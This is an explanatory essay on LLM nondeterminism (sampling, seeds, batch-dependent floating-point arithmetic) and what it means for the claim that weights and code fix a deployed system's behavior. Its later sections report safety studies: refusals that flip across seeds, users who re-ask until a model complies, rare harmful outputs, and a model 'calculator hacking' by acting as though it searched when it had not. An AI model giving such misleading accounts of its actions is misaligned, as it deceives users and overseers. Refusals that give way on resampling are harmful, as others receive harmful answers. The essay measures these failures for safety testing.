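# Whether a deployed AI system's behavior is fixed by its weights and code

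## What does it mean to say that weights and code fix what an AI system does?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-support agents on top of such models. Before releasing a system, a company settles its weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, and its code, which is the software that runs the network. It is natural to suppose that the weights and code together determine what the system will do with any message a user might send, even if nobody could work it out beforehand. A company that tests a model in March and releases it in April relies on something like this supposition when it takes the March results to describe the April system.

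Whether the supposition is true depends on what "fix" means, and on what else goes into the system while it runs.

### The parts of a system

The weights, written θ, are the numbers a neural network learned in training. A saved copy of them is called a checkpoint. The code, written κ, is a stated version of all the software that turns weights and an input into an action.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, describes a customer-support agent that handles refund disputes. When a customer writes in, the agent has four options: look up the order, escalate the case to a person, ask the customer a question, or deny the request.

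The model processes the customer's message as tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. In the tutorial's toy version, the message consists of the tokens "refund", "order" and "please".

A forward pass is one run of the network on a sequence of tokens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. In the toy version, the network has condensed the message into two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. Each option also has a learned pair of numbers. The pair for looking up the order is 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same arithmetic, with a small learned correction for escalation, gives 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking and −1.0 for denying. A real model uses far more than two numbers and spells out an option over several tokens, but the calculation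 has the same form.

A rule then uses the scores to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, which here means looking up the order. Sampling draws a token at random, giving higher-scoring tokens a greater chance. Either way, the new token is added to the sequence and the network runs again.

The context is the full text the model receives on one call. It includes the customer's message, hidden instructions, notes from earlier sessions and the results of any tools the system has used, so the model may well receive different contexts from two customers who type the same words. An agent loop lets a model act as well as write. The code reads the model's output as an action, carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the job ends. The system's environment is whatever outside it responds to those actions, such as a database,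 a website or a person.

### The determinacy premise

The supposition now has an exact form. There is one function F such that, for every prompt x,

y = F(θ, κ, x),

where y is what the system does in response, counting both the words it sends and the actions it takes. This is the determinacy premise: weights and code alone settle what the system does with any input. "Every prompt" includes prompts that nobody has written or ever will.

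Under the premise, θ and κ determine the value of F for every sequence of tokens. The premise does not require that anyone can list these values, and nobody can. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of only twenty tokens.

The idea is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing classed digital computers as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A table gives the next position for each current position and lever setting. Anyone with the table, the starting position and a record of the lever's settings can work out whether the lamp will be on at any later second. The computer then running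 at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states, but Turing held that the same principle applied to it.

Turing contrasted the predictability of discrete-state machines with Laplace's claim that a complete description of the universe at one moment would allow the prediction of every later one. Small errors grow in the physical world, he wrote, and displacing one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines by nature lack this sensitivity. He thought that even for real machines, reasonably accurate knowledge of the current state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of the state many steps later.

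Such a machine can still be hard to predict from outside. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He also admitted that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. So the determinacy premise can be true even if nobody foresees what a large model will do.

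It is harder to say whether Turing's argument supports the premise. His prediction needs the table, the starting state and the whole record of input signals. In y = F(θ, κ, x), the weights and code correspond to the table, and x is the first input. The formula has no term for the starting state or for later inputs. Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) distinguishes automatic machines, whose present configuration determines every move, from choice machines, whose configuration only partly determines their moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* calls the requirement that the configuration determine every move the "determinacy condition". A choice machine fails it because its next state depends on an outside device or operator. A support agent that has asked a customer for an order number and cannot continue without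 the answer looks much more like a choice machine.

In his 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said more briefly that the behavior of a digital computer, once programmed, is "completely determined". Taken alone, that claim is very nearly the determinacy premise. Read alongside the 1950 paper, it seems to be shorthand that leaves out the state and the inputs because his listeners did not need them.

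A second gap is that small numerical differences can grow in language models. Turing granted of discrete-state machines that "strictly speaking there are no such machines", because everything really moves continuously, and he called the discrete switch a convenient fiction. That fiction works well for computer chips, but his further point that small errors do not grow holds less well for language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that minor rounding differences in early tokens can cascade until a reasoning model produces a different chain of thought. The machine is still discrete when this happens, but the hardware or the number of requests the server handles together has changed, and these act as inputs that the user never sees.

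### The arguments the premise leaves out

A fuller formula for a deployed system would be

y = F(θ, κ, x, s, h, m, e).

The four new arguments are easiest to grasp through the ways each could alter what the refund agent does.

| Argument | What it stands for | How it could change the agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| s, the seed | The starting number of the pseudo-random generator that sampling uses; the same seed gives the same draws | A different draw lands on escalation, although looking up the order scores higher |
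| h, hardware and batch | The chips, and the size and contents of the group of requests that the server computes together | The logits shift slightly, which matters when two options nearly tie |
| m, memory | Information the system stored in earlier sessions | A note records that this customer has claimed three refunds this year |
| e, the environment's replies | What databases, websites, tools and people send back | The order database lists the parcel as lost, or fails to answer |

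Each of these raises its own question, and so does θ, because a developer may replace or retrain the weights after release. The formula then needs θ(t), the weights in force at time t. Turing considered a version of this puzzle for a machine that learns. If the machine's rules describe how it reacts whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that the rules which change are of a "less pretentious kind", valid only for a while, and that the complete rules stay the same. The same answer works for a model whose developer fixed an automatic update procedure at release, since the procedure counts as part of κ and the current weights become something like memory. It works less easily when staff decide after release what to retrain the model on, because the code doesn't contain their decision.

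Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes of variation in a similar way, but they include a layer that has no separate letter here. It covers how the surrounding software parses the model's output, when it retries and when it times out. Those rules belong to κ, but the delay caused by a slow database belongs to e.

It is better to think of e as the state of the outside world, which produces some reply to whichever action the agent takes, than as a list of replies set in advance. The replies in a run depend on what the agent does. For example, looking up order A173 and asking the customer a question get different replies from different sources.

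Stored notes and tool results reach the model as text in its context, so a defender of the short formula could let x stand for the whole context and drop m and e. This is right for a single forward pass, although the seed and the hardware remain as separate variables. But x is then no longer just the prompt, which a user can type or a tester can write down in advance. In an agent loop, x is not even complete when the run begins, because parts of it arrive midway from places that neither the user nor the developer controls. The redefined formula is therefore much less interesting, because it no longer implies that the message someone gives the system already settles the answer.

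### Three readings of "fixed"

People who say that weights and code fix a system's behavior may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one is not always evidence against another.

The most literal claim is that the system gives the same result on every run. This is false for commercial services, as anyone can check by sending a prompt twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, notes that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question, and that such services remain non-deterministic even at temperature zero, which normally means greedy decoding. These differences show that something varies between runs, but not that the system is fundamentally random, since the cause may be as ordinary as the number of other users online.

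A weaker claim is that the system gives the same result whenever all the arguments are the same. Hydari and Iqbal defend this for a single model call. They write that the output is a deterministic function of its inputs once the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the state of the pseudo-random generator and the numerical environment are all fixed. The claim is plausible and consistent with every observation that Thinking Machines report. But almost any physical process gives the same result if enough is held fixed, so we learn little about the weights and code in particular from the claim being true. Each argument added to F makes the formula less likely to be wrong, but it also means that θ and κ explain less of the behavior.

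The strongest claim is that an agent's behavior is settled before release, so that on release day there is already a fact about what it will do when a certain customer writes in next Thursday. This can be false even when the weaker claim holds and the weights, code and inputs together allow only one action. Suppose the agent uses greedy decoding on one unchanging machine, and its code makes it escalate whenever the order database shows that the warehouse has lost a parcel. If the warehouse loses the customer's parcel on Wednesday, the agent will escalate on Thursday, but the weights and code at release did not settle that it would. They settled only that it would escalate if the database showed a lost parcel. The disagreement over the determinacy premise is largely about whether "what the system does" should mean anything more than a complete set of such conditionals.

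There is a hint in Turing's radio talk that he would have resisted the strongest claim, or at least its wording. If a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he preferred to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that its behavior was "implicit in the programme". He was discussing who deserves credit for originality, so the remark does not settle the question here. But he was willing to call behavior completely determined and reluctant to call it implicit in the program, which suggests that he saw a difference between the two descriptions.

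### The duplicate test

The duplicate test helps to keep the claims apart. It consists of imagining two systems with identical weights and code, then considering whether they could still behave differently, and why. If they could behave differently on the same prompt, weights and code alone do not fix the behavior, and whatever would cause the difference is another argument of F.

Hydari and Iqbal built a small demonstration with GPT-2, an early and modest language model. Their script loads two copies of the model on a CPU, gives both the same text and the same seed, and samples forty tokens from each. The two sequences should match exactly. If they don't, the likely causes listed in the tutorial include a different library version, a different revision of the model, and the use of a GPU. They used two copies to resemble two servers offering the same model. They note that running one copy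 twice would also work, but only if everything the first run changed were reset exactly.

The test needs a standard for what counts as behaving differently. If two copies of the refund agent both look up the order, but one says "Sure" first and the other says "Of course", that difference would count against the determinacy premise on a strict reading. For most purposes, what matters is whether the copies act differently, as when one opens the order record and the other denies the request, which may cost the customer money.

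The two copies may do different things even if they have the same weights and code, receive the same three-word message, share a seed, run on matching machines and have no memory of earlier customers. This can happen if one checks the order database before the warehouse reports the parcel lost and the other checks it an hour later. Nobody could tell from θ and κ alone which copy did which.

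## Does random sampling leave the output undetermined?

Suppose two copies of the refund agent have the same order database, hardware and stored notes, so they can differ only through sampling. Both have the same logits as before: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking and −1.0 for denying. Whether the copies do the same thing depends on how the software uses those logits to choose an action.

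### From scores to a choice

The software first converts the logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which total 19.125. The probability of looking up the order is 12.182 / 19.125, or about 0.637. The probabilities of escalating, asking and denying are about 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

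A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring option gets more of the probability, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software switches to greedy decoding.

Many systems also discard unlikely options before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities total at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, the refund agent can only look up the order (0.760) or escalate (0.240). With p = 0.9, it keeps three options, since the top two total only 0.839, and denial becomes impossible. These settings are part of the code, so a developer can prevent the agent from taking an action without changing the weights.

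Finally, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637, escalating covers 0.637 to 0.839, asking covers 0.839 to 0.981, and denying covers the rest. A generator supplies one number between 0 and 1, and the decoder picks the option whose range contains it. The table uses the probabilities that Hydari and Iqbal give for three temperatures and adds the action the decoder picks at each one if the number is 0.95.

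| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Action on a draw of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | Escalate |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | Deny |

The same weights, the same message and the same random number give three different actions, because one setting in the code has changed.

A real reply takes a new random draw for every token. If a reply has 200 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact reply is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Almost any long reply was therefore very unlikely to be produced word for word. The probability that the agent denies a refund is much more useful to know, and it is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that amount to a denial.

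### Where the random number comes from

The generator is usually a deterministic algorithm whose output only looks random, so the same seed gives the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal show why this makes the whole reply repeatable. Two copies of a model with the same context compute the same probabilities. If their generators are in the same state, they draw the same number and so pick the same token. Both contexts then grow by that token, both generators advance, and the same reasoning applies to the next token. This argument requires equal contexts to give exactly equal logits, which held for the two copies of GPT-2 that Hydari and Iqbal ran on a CPU.

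With the seed s as an argument, sampling is again a function, y = F(θ, κ, x, s). Whether this preserves the determinacy premise depends on how s is set. If the code used the seed 42 for every request, or computed a seed from the text of the prompt, the rule for setting s would be part of κ and sampling would not undermine the premise.

Deployed services don't normally work like that, since their operators want varied answers. A program that receives no seed commonly takes one from the clock or from the operating system, which collects small irregularities in the timing of hardware events. A server may also keep one generator running across many requests, so a customer's draws depend on how many numbers earlier customers used. Providers seldom publish which method they use. Some let the user supply a seed, but as Hydari and Iqbal note, they may promise only to try to repeat a result, because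 the system behind the service can change.

Turing considered a more radical arrangement in his 1950 paper, a digital computer "with a random element", whose instructions could involve throwing a die or some equivalent electronic process. If physical noise supplies only the seed, anyone who records the seed can replay the reply. If it supplies every draw, s has to stand for the complete list of draws, and no short number will regenerate the reply. Physicists may disagree about whether the noise had to come out as it did, but this hardly matters for the determinacy premise, because neither the noise nor a seed taken from the clock is in the weights or code.

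Turing added that nobody can normally tell from watching a machine whether it has a random element, since a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π would look much the same. Reading the decimals of π four at a time gives 0.1415, 0.9265, 0.3589, 0.7932 and 0.3846. At T = 1, the refund agent using these as its draws would look up the order, ask a question, look up the order, escalate and look up the order. These actions look random, and about a fifth of the actions in a longer log would be escalations. The duplicate test reveals more than watching one machine, because two copies that start at the same digit of π will always agree, while two copies that draw their own random numbers will soon differ.

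### What the weights and code do settle

The claim that weights and code fix the distribution of outputs is different from the claim that they fix the particular output. On the first claim, they give escalation a probability of 0.202 for this message at this temperature, whether or not any customer ever sends it. The second claim is false unless the code also fixes the seed. A defender of the determinacy premise can weaken it to the first claim by letting F return a set of probabilities instead of an action. Duplicates would then share the same odds, much as two fair coins do. This version is far more plausible, although it still assumes that the same input always produces the same logits.

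Repeated tests show the difference between the two claims. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each model the multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same letter at least nine times. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model with about 8 billion weights, was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 but only 50% at temperature 1. Its overall score at temperature 1 still varied little, averaging about 62% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across the ten runs.

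Larger models varied much less in the same trials. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 94% of questions even at temperature 1. The decoder samples at random for models of any size, but when nearly all the probability is on one token, almost every draw gives the same result. The weights therefore determine how much the output varies under sampling.

### What the system would have said

Suppose the agent denies a customer's refund, an outcome that had a probability of 0.019. She complains that it would have looked up her order if she had written a minute later. Philosophers call this kind of claim a counterfactual. In the two best-known accounts, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, its truth depends on what happens in possible situations where she writes a minute later and everything else stays as close as possible to how things really were.

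Stalnaker's account uses a single closest situation. The agent either looks up the order in that situation or doesn't, so either "it would have looked up her order" or "it would not have" must be true. When nothing singles out one situation as the closest, he still accepts the either/or statement, but neither half is determinately true.

On Lewis's account, several situations can tie as closest, and a counterfactual is true only if it holds in all of them. If the draw comes from fresh physical noise, situations in which the system looks up the order are as close as situations in which it does something else. "It would have looked up her order" and "it would not have looked up her order" are then both false. She can truthfully say that it might have looked up the order, or that it would have had about a 64% chance of doing so.

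On Lewis's view, if the noise was never drawn, there is no fact for the weights and code to settle about which output would have come, so the determinacy premise holds only as a claim about odds. On Stalnaker's view, which helps the premise's defender slightly more, one particular output would have come, but it is indeterminate which. The defender could also claim that there is a truth about which output would have come, even though nothing in the world makes it true. That position is consistent, but it abandons the idea behind the premise, which is that the weights and code determine the output.

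The answer is different with a pseudo-random generator. The server's generator would have been in a definite state a minute later, and it seems reasonable to hold that state fixed when looking for the closest situation. Under both accounts, it can then be true that the agent would have looked up the order. But this depends on the server's state, which might have been different if one more customer had written in during that minute.

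The dispute also affects how testers should describe their results. A tester who samples one reply, gets a refusal and reports that the model would refuse this request claims more than either account supports, unless the probability of refusal is close to 1.

### Refusals across seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often that probability falls short. He gave 876 harmful requests from the standard test sets AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 replies in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. A request counted as a flip if its replies did not all receive the same label.

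The average flip rate across the four models was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. Some flips are mild, since a hedged answer in place of a refusal counts as one. Over all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, or 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

The flips at temperature 0 are unexpected, because greedy decoding makes no random draws and the seed should have had no effect. When Larsen compared the replies, he found that Llama gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. He attributes the differences to the arithmetic of GPUs working on batches of requests. The judge also added noise, since it ran at a temperature of 1. Of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies, nine still received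 mixed labels, so at least nine of its 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Larsen could not run this check on Qwen 3 or Gemma.

The 7.8% is thus a mixture of numerical variation and inconsistent judging, so subtracting it from 19.4% gives only a rough estimate of what sampling adds. Five seeds can also miss rare replies. A reply with a 1% chance has only about a 5% chance of appearing in five draws, so the model may still sometimes give a harmful answer to a request that never flipped. The results for small models may overstate the problem for large ones if refusals follow the pattern that Pinhanez and colleagues found for exam answers.

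A persistent user can exploit the variation by asking again. Larsen calculated that, among the 454 pairs of model and request that produced at least one full compliance, the median pair would need two attempts. That figure excludes every request whose chance of compliance was too small to show up in 20 tries, and those requests matter most when a system has many millions of users.

### Outputs too rare to test for

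At a temperature of 0.1, the refund agent's probability of escalating this message drops to about 1 in 100,000. The chance of seeing at least one escalation in 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, but over 10 million uses, escalation should happen about 100 times. A tester would need roughly 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Passing 1,000 tests without a failure is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and a failure at that rate would happen 30,000 times in 10 million uses.

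Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a small test can miss. They asked five models 313 harmful questions, once each with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions under greedy decoding, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

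These counts depend on an automatic judge. With 10,000 samples per question, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the questions as having a harmful answer. If the judge's error rate is the same for every model, the Olmo result limits it to about 1 in 50,000, which is too low to account for Llama's 74.0%. But the judge might err more often on one model's style of answer than on another's.

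Sampling 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, and sampled replies from that version. They then weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model has a 1 in 100 chance of writing a reply and the original has a 1 in a million chance, the reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

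The weights and code determine the probabilities being estimated, even for outputs the original model may never have produced, but each probability applies to one exact wording of a question. Non-adversarial rephrasings by another model often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a probability of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer, compared with 0.19 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

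How often a rare output appears in use therefore also depends on which prompts people send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast this from small tests. They used each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behavior, and concentrated on the worst prompts, where most of the risk usually lies. The largest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts rises. If the worst prompt's probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by about the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and for 100,000 it is about 1 in 60. They fit the trend to the ten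 highest probabilities in the test.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular sentence of instructions. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, the forecasts for the worst prompt understated the risk about a third of the time. They never tested a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and they assumed that the prompts people send later resemble the ones in the test, which won't hold for a user looking for a weakness.

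OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the unreleased model write the next reply. It then used the rate of each kind of misbehavior in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Averaged over three releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, and they were better mainly where rates had really changed.

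Simulation, like any other test, can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%.

Their largest error, on what they call calculator hacking, had a different source. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the rate in the live service was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own live conversations and compared the rates. Differences between the test set-up and the live service explained most of the largest errors, and they suspect the main cause was the different sampling software they used for the tests. If they are right, the odds of calculator hacking depended on the software around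 the model as well as on its weights, and anyone who quotes a probability for a model's behavior has to say which version of that software it applies to.

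## Why can the same prompt get different answers with randomness switched off?

Greedy decoding, used at temperature zero, makes no random draws, yet Larsen's models still gave varying replies, as commercial services do. Thinking Machines notes that the same variation appears when people run open models on their own hardware with the standard serving programs vLLM and SGLang. The variation comes from how computers add numbers, combined with how servers process many users' requests together.

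### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. This lets one format hold both very large and very small numbers, but the computer has to round the result of every addition to that number of digits.

Floating-point addition is non-associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ, because the machine rounds after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and must add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

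A forward pass consists largely of long sums. In the toy refund model, the score for looking up the order was the sum of two products. A real model adds thousands of products for each logit, after many layers of similar sums. If the numbers in any of these sums are added in a different order, the last digits of the logits may change.

### How other users affect the sum

Thinking Machines argues that the timing of the many cores that share a GPU's work, which engineers have often blamed, does not explain the differences in language models' answers. Timing does affect one GPU operation, the atomic add, in which each core adds its part to a running total when it finishes, so the rounding varies with the finishing order. But a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. Kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, usually have enough separate sums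 that each core can compute whole ones. When a kernel must split a sum, it can cut it into fixed pieces and combine them in a fixed order. Thinking Machines also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

In their account, the forward pass repeats exactly whenever the server processes exactly the same requests together, and results vary because the batch changes. With four requests and four cores, a kernel can have each core add up one request's sum. With only one request, three cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split that sum into four pieces, have each core add one, and then combine the subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, as in the three-digit example.

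Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results should be equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The example is extreme because each sum contained products of up to about a million that mostly cancelled out. Each calculation still gives the same result every time it runs.

The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A customer who writes to the refund agent at three in the morning may share a batch with two other people, and at noon with thirty. The batch size determines the order of addition, which determines the last digits of the logits. Thinking Machines adds that the same thing happens on CPUs and on Google's TPU chips.

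Independent measurements support this account over the timing one. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each test sequence alone, ran it alone again as a control, and then ran it in a batch. The control did not change any top-scoring token in any valid run. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, including the number of changed tokens. This is expected if the kernels used the same order of addition for all three sizes, and hard to explain if the cause were cores finishing at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still lists thread scheduling among the causes, although its experiments vary the batch and do not test timing separately.

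Traffic can also affect the answer through prefix caching. A server stores its intermediate results for the opening of a text and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Companies often put the same hidden instructions at the start of every request, so this saves a lot of computation, but it can also change how a kernel groups the numbers in a sum. Thinking Machines give the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32. If it handles 128 entries together, it needs four blocks. If 80 come from the cache and it handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48.

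Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared greedy decoding with and without prefix caching, which reuses stored computation for a prompt's opening. Caching changed the replies to about half of the prompts for Qwen3-8B, an open model, and 30% to 52% across three model families. Whether a prompt's opening is still cached depends partly on what other people sent the server earlier.

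### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines tested the effect on whole replies by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to partway through the sentence about Feynman's birth. From the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. When Thinking Machines replaced the ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size but run somewhat more slowly, all 1,000 replies were identical.

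One might expect 80 distinct replies in 1,000 runs if a limited number of batch shapes each shifted the logits in a fixed way at a few sensitive points. Random sampling would almost certainly have produced 1,000 different replies at that length. Occasional slips from one correct reply don't fit the result either, because the most common reply appeared less than 8% of the time.

Testing one prompt cannot show how often replies differ. Verma sent a fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 produced a different reply, which diverged at token 58. When he later repeated the comparison five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same reply every time.

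### Near ties

A last-digit change can alter a greedy reply only if it changes which token has the highest score. In the refund agent, looking up the order scores 1.15 higher than escalating, so a shift of a few hundredths won't change the choice. If the gap were only 0.01, the same shift could send the case to a person for review.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close the top two tokens' logits must be for batching to change the model's choice. They ran ordinary text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, once with each sequence by itself and once in batches of 32, and compared its top choice for the next token at 32,640 positions. The choice differed at 62 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 1,405 where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

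The size of the shifts depends on the number format. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses only 7 bits for the digits of a number. Float16, also a 16-bit format, uses 10, and the 32-bit float32 uses 23. Each extra bit halves the spacing between neighboring numbers, so the spacing should be 2³ = 8 times wider in bfloat16 than in float16, and 2¹³ = 8,192 times wider in float16 than in float32. In a separate run, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly these ratios between the smallest shifts they observed.

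| Format | Bits for digits | Smallest non-zero shift in the gap | Flips in 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

In both 16-bit formats, about half of the positions showed no shift because rounding removed errors smaller than one step of the format. The table also shows that the 0.19% rate can change with the run and the number format. The float16 rate was a little lower in this run than in the earlier one, and the bfloat16 rate was about 1%.

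The effect of batching also varied irregularly with the length of the text. With sequences of 256 tokens, batching shifted the gap between the top two tokens at about 55% of positions. With sequences of 512 tokens, it shifted none at any batch size tested. At 384 tokens, it shifted none in batches of 32, but about 54% in batches of 8 or 16. The kernels apparently happened to use the same order of addition for some shapes and not for others. Someone who tested only 512-token sequences would wrongly conclude that the model was also repeatable on shorter ones.

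Batching changes tokens at similar rates in larger models. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models with 1 to 14 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems in bfloat16, and found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. In the four ordinary Llama and Qwen models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates.

Their results are less clear-cut than those for the very small model. In a fifth model, a version of Qwen trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the flips brought in a token from outside the top 50, which a near tie can't easily explain. Chu and colleagues also tried to catch flips by rechecking every token with a small lead over the runner-up. On Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking every lead under 2 still left 1.7% of replies different from the reference, and they had to raise the limit to 4 to remove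 the rest. The largest shift they had measured in any of that model's leading logits was 0.91, so even if one logit fell while the other rose, the gap could close by about 1.8 at most. Near ties account for most flips, but shifts larger than those measured must sometimes occur.

Chu and colleagues tracked the intermediate results that Llama-3.1-8B stores for each token. The difference between a batched run and the reference run stayed flat until the first token that differed between them, then jumped about fortyfold. So the rounding errors do not build up from one token to the next. Choosing a single token discards small errors, except when two candidates are nearly tied and an error can change the choice. After such a change, the model continues a different text, and the two replies may have little in common.

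### What the same shifts do when sampling is on

Numerical variation persists when randomness is switched back on. Fu and colleagues measured token probabilities by running each prompt 50 times on four models and four kinds of accelerator, including one from Huawei. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

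Under softmax, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times that amount. A logit shift of 0.0625 moves the probability by about 1.6 percentage points when p = 0.5, but by only about 0.06 points when p = 0.99.

If batching raises the refund agent's score for looking up the order by 0.0625, the probability of a lookup at T = 1 rises from 0.637 to 0.651. A random draw of 0.645 then produces a lookup instead of an escalation, so a fixed seed no longer guarantees a fixed action. The weaker determinacy premise, that weights and code determine the odds of each action but not which one is taken, is also not exactly true, because the odds shift with traffic, in this example by about a percentage point.

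Fu and colleagues found that the variation grew with batch size, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found it hardly changed between batches of 2 and 64. One team compared repeated batched runs with each other, while the other compared a batched run with an unbatched one. Neither result settles what happens in a large service, where thousands of requests may start and finish during a single reply.

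### From single tokens to whole answers

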